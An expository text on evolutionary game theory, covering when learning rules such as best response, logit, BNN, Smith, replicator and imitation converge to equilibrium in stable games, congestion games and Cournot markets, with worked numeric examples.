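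A learning rate that shrinks over time doesn't require that knowledge. If ε is 1/√n on day n and traffic stays the same, the rate eventually falls below any limit. For N = 796 this happens on day 10,000, after 27 years of commuting. The split is unstable until then, and afterwards commuters learn ever more slowly, so they adapt poorly if a road closes. Chotibut and colleagues show that traffic growing in proportion to √n can keep the rate from ever becoming small enough. With identical roads, traffic of 8√n keeps the split unstable forever. That is 800 on day 10,000 and 1,600 on day 40,000.

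How much this matters for real roads depends on the assumptions that roads stay the same size as traffic grows, so delays grow without limit, and that commuters all react to absolute delays on the same day. If new lanes keep pace with traffic, or if commuters respond to delays as a percentage of their usual trip, then a needn't grow with N. If only a few commuters reconsider each day, the population as a whole takes smaller steps than each of them does.

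## Games with three or more strategies

With two roads, one number describes the traffic, because everybody who isn't on the first road is on the second. With three roads, one number isn't enough, and as with the three beaches, choosing one road over another isn't doing more or less of something. The earlier proofs don't apply here because they compared a falling response with a rising line, and with three roads there is no such response.

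Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, replaced the falling response with a condition that needs no order. Let F(x) be the list of payoffs to all the strategies in state x. A population game is stable if, for any two states x and y,

(y − x)′(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0.

The left side is the sum, over all strategies, of the change in a strategy's share times the change in its payoff. Suppose a visit to any of three beaches is worth 10 minus 10 times the share of people there. If the shares change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the payoffs change from 5, 7 and 8 to 6, 7 and 7. The sum is (−0.1)(1) + 0 + (0.1)(−1) = −0.2, which is negative because the payoff rose at the beach that lost visitors and fell at the one that gained them.

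Hofbauer and Sandholm call this property self-defeating externalities. When a small group switches strategies, the payoff of the strategy they adopt can't improve by more than the payoff of the strategy they left. For smooth payoffs, the condition is z′DF(x)z ≤ 0, where z is any list of changes in the shares that adds up to zero, and DF(x) is the table of slopes that shows how each share affects each payoff. A game is strictly stable if the sum is negative whenever the two states differ, and null stable if it is always zero.

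Many later authors call stable games "contractive". Sandholm explains the idea with two populations, at states x and y, that each move in the direction of their current payoffs. The squared distance between them changes at the rate 2(y − x)′(F(y) − F(x)), which is never positive in a stable game, so they never move apart.

With two strategies, the inequality says something familiar. One strategy's gain in share is the other's loss, so the sum becomes

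(y₁ − x₁) × (change in F₁ − F₂).

This sum is never positive if and only if the payoff advantage of strategy 1 doesn't rise as more people use it. On the lake with a thousand boats, the advantage of going out is 40 − 80x, so the sum is −80 times the squared change in x.

The running example is also stable if owners choose from a finite list of amounts. When the mean changes by d, the payoff to fishing an amount a changes by −s·a·d. If we multiply this by the change in each amount's share and add the results, we get −s·d². This sum is zero for two different states with the same mean, so the game isn't strictly stable.

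### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which strategies have no natural order. Suppose members of a large population meet at random to play it, with a payoff of w for a win and −l for a loss.

| Payoff to | meeting rock | meeting paper | meeting scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −l | w |
| paper | w | 0 | −l |
| scissors | −l | w | 0 |

If a small share ε of the population switches from rock to paper, paper's payoff falls by wε, because there are fewer rocks to beat. Rock's payoff falls by lε, because there is more paper to lose to. Paper therefore becomes less attractive relative to rock if w is larger than l. For any changes in the three shares, the sum in the inequality is

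−(w − l)(z_R² + z_P² + z_S²)/2.

The game is strictly stable if w > l, null stable if w = l, and not stable if w < l. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the three cases good, standard and bad rock-paper-scissors. In all three, the only equilibrium has a third of the population playing each strategy.

The best-response dynamic behaves differently in the three cases. Let w = 2 and l = 1, and suppose that everyone starts with rock. Revising players switch to paper until 60 per cent of the population plays it. Scissors then becomes the best response, later rock, and so on. The best response earns 0 against itself, so its payoff shrinks at rate 1 as players switch to it. The highest payoff therefore starts at 2 and is 2e^(−t) after t mean revision times. But the mean of the three payoffs is always (w − l)/3 = 1/3. The highest payoff can fall to that level only when all three are equal, which happens only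 in equilibrium. The population therefore reaches equilibrium when 2e^(−t) = 1/3, after 1.79 mean revision times.

With w = 1 and l = 2, the mean payoff at the equilibrium is −1/3. Unless the population starts exactly there, the best payoff approaches 0 instead, so the population never settles. It ends up going round a fixed triangle of states, with each strategy's share moving between 1/7 and 4/7. Each lap takes 2.08 times the mean revision time.

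Bad rock-paper-scissors has a unique equilibrium, but even continuous adjustment can fail to reach it. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that most standard examples of non-convergence are games with a unique equilibrium.

### Roads that share traffic

Congestion games are the main economic example of stable games. Each commuter picks a route made up of several links, such as a bridge and a ring road, and the delay on each link rises with the number of drivers who use it. If we add up the changes in payoffs link by link instead of route by route, the sum in the inequality becomes

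−(change in traffic on the link) × (change in delay on the link),

added up over all links. More traffic on a link means more delay, so every term is zero or negative. This holds however the routes overlap.

Congestion games of this kind also have a concave potential function, which curves downwards like a dome. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that every game with a concave potential function is stable. But a potential function exists only if drivers on different routes affect one another equally.

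Suppose there are three routes to work, and the traffic on each delays its own drivers by twice the share of drivers who use it. Route B crosses route A and has priority, so traffic on B also delays drivers on A. The delay on A is then 2x_A + x_B, while drivers on A cause no delay on B. Because of this asymmetry, the game has no potential function. It is still strictly stable, because the sum in the inequality is −2(z_A² + z_B² + z_C²) − z_A·z_B, and the last term is too small to offset the first. Transport researchers, including Michael Smith and Stella Dafermos, used such games around 1980 to model traffic in which drivers on different routes affect each other unequally.

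Some games with a potential function are not stable. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (Kara, Martins and Arcak, 2022) gives a coordination game as an example. Its players do better when more people choose their strategy, which is the opposite of a self-defeating externality.

### Payoffs that point towards equilibrium

To see why stable games tend to settle, start with the definition of a Nash equilibrium x*. At the equilibrium payoffs, no other mix of strategies y earns more than x* does, so (y − x*)′F(x*) ≤ 0. Adding the stability inequality for x* and y gives

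(y − x*)′F(y) ≤ 0 for every state y.

So in every state, a player who chose strategies in their equilibrium proportions would earn at least the population average. On the lake with 300 boats out, fishing earns 16. An owner who goes out half the time earns 8 on average, while the average for all owners is 4.8. With 700 boats out, that owner loses 8 on average, while the average loss for all owners is 11.2.

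A small step from y in the direction of the payoffs never takes the population further from x*. In good rock-paper-scissors, it brings the population closer. In the standard game, the payoffs point at right angles to the line from y to x*, so following them exactly would move the population in a circle around x*.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that in a stable game a state is an equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the same inequality for every y. If two states satisfy it, so does any mixture of them, so the equilibria form a convex set. On the lake where tiredness grows in proportion to the amount fished, for example, every distribution with a mean of 1/3 is an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of two such distributions. A strictly stable game has only one equilibrium.

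The game in which players meet in pairs and push 0, 1 or 2 fails this test. Everyone pushing 1 is an equilibrium, and so is an even split between 0 and 2. The mix halfway between them, with half the population pushing 1 and a quarter pushing each of the others, is not an equilibrium, because pushing 1 earns −0.25 and the other two each earn 0. The game is not stable, although its actions are strategic substitutes.

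### A quantity that always falls

Players don't follow the payoffs exactly, so the proof of convergence must also account for how they switch strategies. For the best-response dynamic, Hofbauer and Sandholm use the gap G between the highest payoff and the population's average payoff. G is zero in equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Two things change G as players switch. First, players move to the best strategy, which raises the average. At the current payoffs this closes the gap at rate G. Second, the payoffs themselves change. Because the game is stable, the best strategy's payoff doesn't improve relative to the payoffs of the strategies that players are leaving, so this can't widen the gap. Together,

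dG/dt ≤ −G.

G is guaranteed to fall at the same rate as the distance from equilibrium in a population that responds to one total. In good rock-paper-scissors, with w = 2, l = 1 and everyone starting on rock, G falls from 2 to 0.56 by the time 60 per cent of players have switched to paper, which is below the bound of 0.8.

A different quantity falls under rules other than best response, four of which are standard. Under the logit dynamic, players usually pick better strategies but sometimes make mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic, players compare each strategy's payoff with the population's average payoff. Under the Smith dynamic, which comes from transport research, they compare each strategy's payoff with their own current payoff. Under the replicator dynamic, players copy others who earn more.

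| Dynamic | How revising players switch | Quantity that falls in a stable game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | To the strategy with the highest payoff | Highest payoff minus average payoff |
| Logit | Mostly to better strategies, sometimes to worse ones | A version of the same gap that allows for mistakes |
| BNN | To strategies that earn more than average, in proportion to the excess | Half the sum of the squared positive excesses |
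| Smith | To strategies that earn more than their own, in proportion to the gain | Half the sum of the squared gains open to a player, averaged over players |
| Replicator | To strategies of others who earn more | A measure of distance from the equilibrium (strictly stable games only) |

The quantities for the first three come from the players' switching rule. Under BNN, players switch to a strategy at a rate equal to its excess payoff, if that is positive. These rates are the slopes of a single function, half the sum of the squared positive excesses, which is the Lyapunov function when evaluated at the current payoffs. Its rate of change is again the sum of a part that is never positive, because of stability, and a part that is negative, because players move to better strategies. The set of equilibria therefore attracts the population from every starting point.

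The logit dynamic has a slightly different end point, because players keep making mistakes. It converges to a single state that is close to the set of Nash equilibria when mistakes are rare.

Results for the replicator dynamic are weaker. The population converges to the equilibrium if the game is strictly stable and every strategy is in use at the start, but it may not converge in null stable games. In rock-paper-scissors, each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Adding the three rates gives the growth rate of the product of the shares. When w = l, the three payoffs add up to zero and the average payoff is zero, so the product never changes. For example, a population that starts with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 cycles around the equilibrium forever, and the product of its shares stays at 0.018. When w > l, the product rises towards 1/27, or about 0.037, which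 is its value when all shares are equal.

The replicator's Lyapunov function also depends on where the equilibrium is, and Hofbauer and Sandholm remark that the convergence result doesn't seem robust to changes in the switching rule. In 2015, Sandholm listed convergence under other imitative dynamics as an open question.

All these proofs assume that the population adjusts continuously. The choice between two congested roads is a stable game, but commuters who adjust in large enough steps still end up in cycles or chaos.

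### Moving towards higher payoffs is not enough

Any rule by which players move to better strategies leads the population to equilibrium in a game with a potential function, but not in every stable game. For games with a potential function, Hofbauer and Sandholm require only positive correlation, which means that whenever the population moves, players' switches raise the average payoff, calculated at current payoffs. The potential function then rises until the population reaches equilibrium.

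A stable game need not have a potential function. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the payoff vector is perpendicular to the direction back to equilibrium, so a population that moves roughly in the direction of the payoffs can drift towards or away from equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a rule that makes the population drift outwards. Players use a version of BNN and switch only to strategies that earn more than average, but they rarely switch to a strategy while the one it beats is doing well. For example, while paper earns more than ε above average, players switch to scissors, which beats paper, at only ε² times the usual rate. If ε is below 1/10, the population ends up in a cycle from many starting points.

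Suppose most people play rock, so players start switching to paper. As paper spreads, scissors begins to earn more than average, but players keep switching to paper until its advantage is almost gone. By then the population is far past the point where scissors became the better choice. The same happens with scissors and then with rock. The rule satisfies positive correlation throughout.

Integrability rules out such cycling. A rule is integrable if its switching rates are the partial derivatives of a single function of the excess payoffs, as they are under BNN. This holds whenever the rate of switching to a strategy depends only on that strategy's own excess payoff. In the cycling example, the rate also depends on another strategy's payoff, in a way that follows the order in which the strategies beat one another. Roughly, under an integrable rule, the rate of switching to one strategy gives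 no information, on average, about the payoffs of the others.

In standard rock-paper-scissors, the effect is geometric. The switching rule always moves the population towards some target mix of strategies. Around a circle of states centred on the equilibrium, the payoffs change steadily, and integrability means that the switching rates, multiplied by these changes and added up over a full turn, come to zero. On average, the targets are therefore level with the centre, neither on the population's side of it nor on the far side. A population on the circle moves inwards when it heads for a target level with the centre. In the cycling example, players keep aiming at a corner that the population has nearly reached, so the target is too often on the population's side.

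Rules that compare pairs of strategies, as in the Smith dynamic, need a different condition. The rate of switching to a strategy may depend on that strategy and on the size of the gain, but not on which strategy the player is leaving. Otherwise players could abandon good strategies faster than bad ones.

### Rules and games as a feedback loop

Engineers have recast these proofs in terms of feedback. A learning rule turns payoffs into population shares, and the game turns those shares back into payoffs. In electrical engineering, a component is passive if it can't give out more energy than it has taken in, and two passive components connected in a suitable loop form a stable system.

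The matching property for learning rules is δ-passivity. It concerns a running total, found by multiplying each payoff's rate of change by the rate of change of that strategy's share, summing over strategies, and accumulating the result over time. Under a δ-passive rule, this total never falls below some fixed level, however the payoffs change. In a stable game the total never rises, so it must level off. In a strictly stable game, it can level off only if changes in the strategy shares slow down.

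In *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025) classify the standard BNN, Smith and logit rules as δ-passive. The replicator isn't δ-passive, but it has a related property that compares play with an equilibrium, and that is enough for convergence in strictly stable games. They also prove that any rule whose total regret stays bounded converges to the equilibrium of every strictly stable game.

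The BNN, Smith and logit rules reach equilibrium in stable games, but their regret can grow without limit when the payoffs don't come from such a game. In one test, one action always paid 0.5 and the other's payoff followed a sine wave between −1 and 1. Players using BNN, Smith and logit earned about 0.374, 0.453 and 0.36 on average, less than the 0.5 they would have earned by always choosing the first action.

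The feedback view also covers payoffs that depend on the past. Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, extend the convergence results to players who respond to smoothed payoffs, as people do when news of a change reaches them slowly, or who anticipate where payoffs are heading. Kara and colleagues instead change when players can revise their strategies, requiring them to finish a fixed sequence of tasks before switching, as a driver must complete a trip. The population still converges in games with a potential function, and in stable games under extra conditions.

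Passivity can also be necessary to guarantee stability across a class of games. Mabrok and Shamma (2016), in *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games*, show that any rule lacking a passivity property is unstable in some generalised stable game, where payoffs can depend on past play. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result in ordinary games for variants of the replicator in which players also respond to a processed version of past payoffs. If the processing isn't passive, then for any number of strategies from three up, there is a strictly stable game whose equilibrium is unstable under that variant.

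The results so far restrict the rule and allow any stable game. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, restrict the game instead. They find one Lyapunov function for every rule that satisfies positive correlation and rests only at best responses, so a planner needn't know which of these rules people use. Their condition on payoffs allows for memory, and in games without memory it holds exactly when there is a potential function. In their example, drivers on a congested network pay an extra toll on links where traffic is growing. Good rock-paper-scissors has no potential function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

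### Stable games and strategic substitutes

Stable games and games of strategic substitutes overlap, but neither class contains the other. To compare them, we need a definition of substitutes that applies to a distribution of players over ordered strategies. In Sandholm's definition of complements, when some players switch from one strategy to the next higher one, the gain from any such switch must not fall. For substitutes, the gain must not rise.

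Good rock-paper-scissors is strictly stable but fails this condition in every order. If a small share ε of players move up from rock to paper in the order rock, paper, scissors, then scissors earns more, because it has more paper to beat and fewer rocks to lose to, and paper earns less. The gain from moving up from paper to scissors therefore rises by (2w + l)ε. The other five orders fail for the same reason, since they only rename the strategies or reverse the order.

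Strategic substitutes can also violate the stability inequality when everybody responds to a single total. Suppose each owner fishes with no net, one net or two nets, which disturb the fish by 0, 1 or 4 units. The total K is the mean disturbance across owners. An owner's payoff is g(a) − aK, where a is the number of nets and g(0) = 0, g(1) = 3 and g(2) = 5.

An owner's best response is two nets when K < 2, one net when K is between 2 and 3, and none when K > 3. These best responses cause less disturbance on average as K rises, so the earlier proof for the best-response dynamic works with K in place of the mean, and K converges to 2 from any starting point. At this equilibrium, two thirds of the owners use one net and one third use two.

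Now compare a population in which everyone uses one net with a population in which two thirds stay home and one third use two nets. For every three owners who give up a single net, two go home and one takes a second net, so the shares change in the proportions (2, −3, 1). K rises from 1 to 4/3. The payoff to staying home doesn't change, the payoff to one net falls by 1/3, and the payoff to two nets falls by 2/3. The sum in the stability inequality is

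(2/3)(0) + (−1)(−1/3) + (1/3)(−2/3) = 1/9,

which is positive, so the game isn't stable.

The inequality fails because the mean number of nets fell, from 1 to 2/3, while the disturbance rose. In this game the sum is always minus the change in the mean number of nets times the change in K, so it is never positive only if the two always move in the same direction. They do with two choices, but with three they do only if each extra net adds the same amount of disturbance, as each extra unit of fishing does in the running example. So a game with one total can have falling responses and still not be stable if players don't contribute to the total in proportion to how much they suffer from it. The convergence proof here covers the best-response dynamic, and the theorems on stable games don't extend it to the BNN or Smith dynamics.

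*Herd Behaviors in Epidemics*, which studies a population game with strategic substitutes, also describes learning in such games as more complicated than in games of complements.

Learning converges in some games that are not stable and whose strategies have no order. *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2023) gives an example with two groups of drivers and three roads. For the first group, the cost of road 1 equals its total traffic from both groups, while roads 2 and 3 always cost 1 and 2. For the second group, the cost of road 2 equals its total traffic, while roads 1 and 3 always cost 2 and 1. The stability inequality fails even when the two groups are weighted differently, and the game has no potential function. Yet the logit dynamic converges from every starting point, however often drivers make mistakes. The paper proves this for a class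 of games by following the total traffic on each road rather than each group's choices. The proof requires only that more traffic on a road never makes that road more attractive to anyone.

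## A few players instead of a continuum

Most of the convergence proofs so far assume that no player can change the total alone. That is nearly true on a lake with a thousand boats, but not in a market with three or four firms. If a firm that makes a quarter of all the cement produces more, the price falls noticeably, and the firm earns less on the cement it was already selling. Augustin Cournot described this kind of competition in 1838, and economists still use his model for markets where firms choose how much to produce.

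Suppose n firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 13 − Q when they produce Q in total. A firm that produces q earns q(12 − Q). If the other firms produce S between them, this is q(12 − S − q), which is highest at

q = (12 − S)/2.

Each firm therefore cuts its output by half a unit when the others produce one more unit in total, so the quantities are strategic substitutes. In equilibrium every firm produces 12/(n + 1).

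### When every firm responds at once

Suppose that every year all firms choose the best response to what the others produced the year before. Subtracting the equilibrium from the formula above shows that a firm's new gap from its equilibrium output is −1/2 times the sum of the other firms' old gaps. If we add this up over all firms, each old gap appears n − 1 times, so

new Q − Q* = −((n − 1)/2)(Q − Q*).

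The difference between any two firms' outputs halves every year, so the firms eventually all produce nearly the same amount and only the total can keep swinging. The table shows what happens if every firm starts by producing 2.

| Firms | Equilibrium output of each | Gap multiplied each year by | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −1/2 | 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.88, … |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, … |
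| 4 | 2.4 | −3/2 | 2, 3, 1.5, 3.75, 0.38, 5.44, 0, 6, 0, 6, … |

Two firms converge to equilibrium, three oscillate around it forever by the same amount, and four or more move away from it. Reghinos Theocharis published this result in 1960, though Tord Palander had already made the argument in 1939.

The condition matches the one for the lake. If all firms produce the same amount, their best response has steepness s = (n − 1)/2, which is below 1 only for two firms. If each firm moves only a fraction λ of the way to its best response, the swings die out when λ < 4/(n + 1). The limit is 80 per cent of the way each year for four firms and 20 per cent for nineteen.

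The swings can't grow forever, because output can't be negative. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that with linear demand, play always ends in equilibrium or a two-period cycle, even if the firms' costs differ. Longer cycles and chaos remain impossible if firms move only part of the way toward their best responses.

In some of these cycles, all firms shut down every other year, as the four firms in the table do. In others, one or two low-cost firms stay open while the rest shut down and reopen. Suppose three of the four firms have a cost of 6 per unit and the fourth still has a cost of 1. If no firm is producing at the start, the low-cost firm ends up alternating between 6 and 3 units, and each of the others between 2 and 0. In equilibrium, the low-cost firm would produce 5.4 units and each of the others 0.4.

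### One firm at a time

The swings disappear if the firms take turns. Four identical firms that start with no output produce 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 in the first round, 3.38, 3.19, 2.34 and 1.55 in the second, and 2.46, 2.82, 2.58 and 2.07 in the third, approaching 2.4 each.

To prove that this works for any number of firms, we can use the potential function

P = 12Q − (sum of the squares qᵢ²) − (sum of the products qᵢqⱼ over all pairs of firms).

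The terms of P that contain firm i's output are 12qᵢ − qᵢ² − qᵢS, where S is the other firms' total output. They sum to qᵢ(12 − S − qᵢ), which is firm i's profit. The other terms stay the same when firm i changes its output, so P changes by exactly as much as firm i's profit does.

When a firm moves to its best response, its profit rises by the square of the change in its output, and P rises by the same amount. P can't exceed its maximum, which is 57.6 for four firms, so the moves must shrink towards zero. Since P is shaped like a dome, the only point where no firm wants to move is the top, which is the equilibrium. In the example, P is 47.8 after the first round and 56.1 after the second.

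When all four firms jump from 0 to 6 at once, P falls from 0 to −72. Each firm would have gained 36 by moving alone, but each ignores the effect of the other three moves on the price.

The firms' outputs move towards the maximum of P, though no firm aims to maximize it. P equals the firms' joint profit plus the products of all pairs of outputs, so it peaks at a higher total output than joint profit does. Together, four firms would earn 36 by producing 6, but in equilibrium they produce 9.6 and earn 23.

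Firms don't have to take strict turns. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) prove that if firms choose outputs from a grid and each has an independent chance of revising in each period, best responses lead to the equilibrium with probability one. Sooner or later the firms happen to revise in an order that takes them there, and then no firm wants to change its output.

### Potentials for other games with a total

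In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on the sum of everyone's actions. Examples include Cournot competition, a fishery with a few boats, and neighbours who pay for a shared road. The potential above relies on a linear demand curve, but a similar function exists whenever best responses fall as the others' total rises.

Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, gives a formula for it. Draw player i's best response as a falling curve, with the others' total S on the horizontal axis, and let Fᵢ(x) be the area under the curve that lies below height x. Then take

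P = (sum of Fᵢ(xᵢ) over all players) − (sum of the products xᵢxⱼ over all pairs).

When player i raises xᵢ slightly, Fᵢ gains a thin horizontal strip whose length is the range of totals to which the best response is above xᵢ. The products subtract S times the increase in xᵢ, where S is the current total. So P rises if the strip is longer than S, which happens when the best response to S is above xᵢ, and falls if the best response is below xᵢ. P is therefore highest when player i plays a best response. In the Cournot example, the strip at height x has length 12 − 2x, the area is 12x − x², and P is the same function as before.

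This P need not rise by as much as the player's payoff, but it ranks the best response first, and that is enough. If each player has finitely many actions, play can't return to an earlier state, so a sequence of best responses must end at a Nash equilibrium. Kukushkin (2004), in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*, had already proved that every such sequence ends there. (A player who starts at an action that is never a best response may leave P unchanged with their first move, but this can happen only once for each player.)

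The equilibrium need not be unique. Suppose that each of the four firms has to pay 10 a year to keep a factory open. A firm then produces (12 − S)/2 if S is at most 5.67, and otherwise closes. This best response still falls as S rises, but it drops from about 3.2 to zero when S passes 5.67. If one firm produces 6, no other firm opens, so there are four equilibria with a single producer. There are also six in which two firms produce 4 each and the others stay closed. The equilibrium the firms reach depends on where they start and who moves first. If all four firms start closed, the first to move becomes a monopolist.

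Economists usually prove that an equilibrium exists by assuming that actions vary smoothly and that payoffs have a single peak. A shipyard that can't build half a ship violates the first assumption, and the factory example violates the second. A game with a potential needs neither. Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2006), in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, use a potential to show that aggregative games with substitutes or complements, including Cournot markets with indivisible output, have equilibria in which nobody needs to randomise. Jensen, in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials* (2010), extends the method to payoffs that depend on more than a sum, such as a combination of the mean and the variance of everyone's actions. Players can also put different weights on one another's actions, as long as the weights are mutual. One of Kukushkin's examples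 is a group of parking-lot owners whose lamps also light the neighbouring lots.

If actions are continuous, convergence requires more conditions than the existence of an equilibrium does. In another of Kukushkin's examples, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and their best responses fall in infinitely many small jumps. Player 1 starts at 0 and player 2 at 1. They take turns choosing 1/4, 3/4, 3/8, 5/8 and so on, and both approach 1/2. But player 2's best response to 1/2 is 1/4, so they are not approaching an equilibrium. This cannot happen if best responses have no jumps or if the number of actions is finite.

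### Trying things at random

To compute a best response, a firm has to know the demand curve and its rivals' output. Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, study players who know neither. In each step, a randomly chosen player tries a random action and keeps it only if it gives a higher payoff than the old one.

Their main condition is that every best response has a slope above −1. Then, if the others produce one more unit, a firm cuts its output by less than one unit, so total output still rises. In Cournot markets, the slope is above −1 whenever the difference between the price and the cost of one more unit shrinks as the firm expands. In the example with constant costs, the slope is −1/2.

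The condition makes it possible to describe each player by a response to the whole total, including the player's own action. Let Mᵢ(Q) be the output that is best for firm i if the total, with that output included, is Q. In the example, q = (12 − S)/2 and S = Q − q together give Mᵢ(Q) = 12 − Q. Now suppose that each firm moves smoothly towards this output:

dqᵢ/dt = Mᵢ(Q) − qᵢ.

Adding up the equations for all firms gives

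dQ/dt = (sum of all Mᵢ(Q)) − Q,

which contains only Q. For n identical firms it is dQ/dt = 12n − (n + 1)Q. A single number whose rate of change depends only on its current value can't cycle, because it would have to pass through some value once on the way up and once on the way down. Q therefore settles, and each firm's output settles with it.

If all the slopes are negative, every Mᵢ falls as Q rises, so their sum equals Q at only one point. This is the same argument as in the continuum, where a falling curve crosses a rising line, and it works for any number of players. The market with factory costs has several equilibria because its best responses drop too suddenly to satisfy the slope condition.

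The equations add up neatly because they use the whole total instead of the others' total. In 1985, al-Nowaihi and Levine proved that the ordinary best-response dynamic, in which each firm responds to S, converges when there are at most five firms. They also showed that earlier claims of convergence for any number of firms were mistaken.

A small step towards Mᵢ(Q) always raises firm i's payoff, so firms that try changes at random can follow the smooth path closely by chance. Given unlimited time they will, and so they come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Whether they stay close depends on the signs of the slopes. Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that in almost all such games the random process converges from any starting point if, at each equilibrium that is stable under the smooth process, the slopes are all negative or all positive.

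When best responses have negative slopes, a potential explains why players stay near an equilibrium. In the linear Cournot game, any profitable move raises the potential P, even if it isn't the best move, so firms that start near the maximum of P stay near it. The same holds near an equilibrium of other games with negative slopes, where the best responses are almost straight lines.

The signs of the players' responses to each other matter even with two players. In the counterexample, both players choose numbers between −2 and 2, and each earns more the closer their number is to their best response. Player 1's best response is −1/2 times player 2's number, and player 2's is ten times player 1's number, limited to the allowed range. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

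If player 1 is at 0.1 and player 2 at 0, any number between 0 and 2 is an improvement for player 2. Suppose player 2 moves to 1. Now any number between −1.1 and 0.1 is an improvement for player 1, so player 1 may move to −0.5. Both are then much further from equilibrium. Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that if player 2's response is steep enough, play almost never converges and instead returns to every part of the square of possible actions infinitely often. The smooth process converges in the same game because small steps don't overshoot.

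No function like P exists for the counterexample. Ewerhart (2017) proves that a smooth game can have a potential, even in a weak sense, only if at every interior equilibrium each pair of players has either strategic substitutes or strategic complements. In the counterexample, the actions are strategic substitutes for one player and strategic complements for the other.

If players choose from a finite grid that contains the equilibrium actions, the process ends at an equilibrium of the gridded game without any condition on the signs, since there is always some chance of landing exactly on it. But in the counterexample, the average time to get there goes to infinity as the grid gets finer.

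These results also depend on one player moving at a time. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018) point out in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* that players who all try actions at once can easily cycle. They also describe a model by Steffen Huck and colleagues in which Cournot firms all adjust their output at the same time. Each firm keeps changing its output in one direction while its profit rises and reverses when its profit falls, and the firms end up at the output that maximises their joint profit.

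That happens because each firm mistakes the effect of everyone's output changes for the effect of its own. If four firms at the equilibrium output of 2.4 all cut back slightly, the price rises and they all earn more, so they keep cutting until they produce 1.5 each. Bervoets and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this. Each player tests a small change in a randomly chosen direction, then moves in proportion to the measured gain or loss. Since the players choose their directions independently, the effects of the others' tests cancel out on average. This rule leads to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in a broad class of games with a potential, if the equilibria are isolated points.

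### Copying the winner

Firms that copy their most profitable rival move away from equilibrium in the other direction, towards higher output. Suppose four firms each produce the equilibrium amount of 2.4 and earn 5.76. If one firm produces 3 by mistake, total output rises to 10.2. That firm then earns 3 × 1.8 = 5.40, and the others each earn 2.4 × 1.8 = 4.32. The firm earns less than before but now has the highest profit in the industry, so the others copy it. When all four produce 3, total output is 12 and nobody earns anything.

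They don't go back, either. If one firm cuts its output from 3 to 2, its profit rises from 0 to 2, but the other three now earn 3 each. The firm that cut now ranks last, so it returns to 3.

In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), Vega-Redondo proved that this pattern is general. If all firms have the same costs, copy whichever quantity earned most in the last period and very rarely make mistakes, they spend almost all their time at the Walrasian quantity, which is what they would produce if each treated the price as fixed. When all firms produce some other quantity, a single mistake is enough to move them to the Walrasian one, but more than one is needed to move them away from it.

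A firm's output changes the price for all firms alike, so comparing profits across firms doesn't reveal this effect. Copiers therefore act as though they couldn't influence the price. In a continuum they would be right, and the quantity that earns more than the others would also be the best response. With n firms in the example, the Nash total is 12n/(n + 1) and the competitive total is 12, a gap of 2.4 for four firms and 0.12 for a hundred.

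*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the result to a class of aggregative games that includes shared natural resources. A few fishers who copy whoever earns most would thus overfish their lake even more than in the Nash equilibrium. However, *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that with the slightest difference in costs between firms, every outcome in which all firms choose the same quantity occurs some fraction of the time in the long run. In the paper's laboratory markets, quantities were still close to the competitive level.

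Copiers do well against firms that respond optimally. If three firms copy and produce 3 each, while the fourth plays its best response of 1.5, the copiers earn 4.5 each and the best responder earns 2.25, because it responds to their high output by producing less. Schipper proved in 2009 that copiers earn more on average than best responders if nobody changes their rule, and conjectured that copying would take over if firms could switch.

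Ding and colleagues find that it need not. In their model, firms occasionally reconsider which of the two rules to use. They compare the average profits each firm has earned since adopting its current rule, up to some maximum number of periods, and may adopt the rule of the firm with the highest average. Firms switch only to rules already in use, except by mistake, and they sometimes make mistakes in choosing quantities too. Without mistakes, all firms end up with the same rule and produce the same quantity.

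Best responders can take over from copiers. Suppose four copiers have each produced 3 and earned nothing for nine years. One firm then switches to best responses by mistake and earns 2.25 in its first year. The other three each earn 4.5 that year, but their ten-year average is only 0.45. Best responding has the higher average, so they may adopt it, and once they all have, the firms reach the Nash equilibrium.

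In the other direction, a best responder at the Nash equilibrium that switches to copying keeps the same output and profit, so the others may switch as well. A single mistake in quantity can then move them to the competitive outcome.

If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about quantities, two outcomes survive in the long run: everyone plays best responses at the Nash quantity, or everyone copies at the competitive quantity. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, copiers may also settle at other quantities. In the example with two firms, the theorem allows each firm any output from 4 to 8. With four firms and a fine grid, it allows anything from 0 to 12, including the 1.5 that maximises their joint profit, so it hardly narrows down what they will do.

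The success of best responders depends partly on how firms compare profits. In the nine-year example, best responders succeed because their record leaves out the bad years. They could not succeed this way if firms compared only the latest year's profits. But Ding and colleagues also find a way for them to succeed without this advantage, in which a firm switches rules before it changes its output. Both rules then have the same record, so the other firms may switch too.

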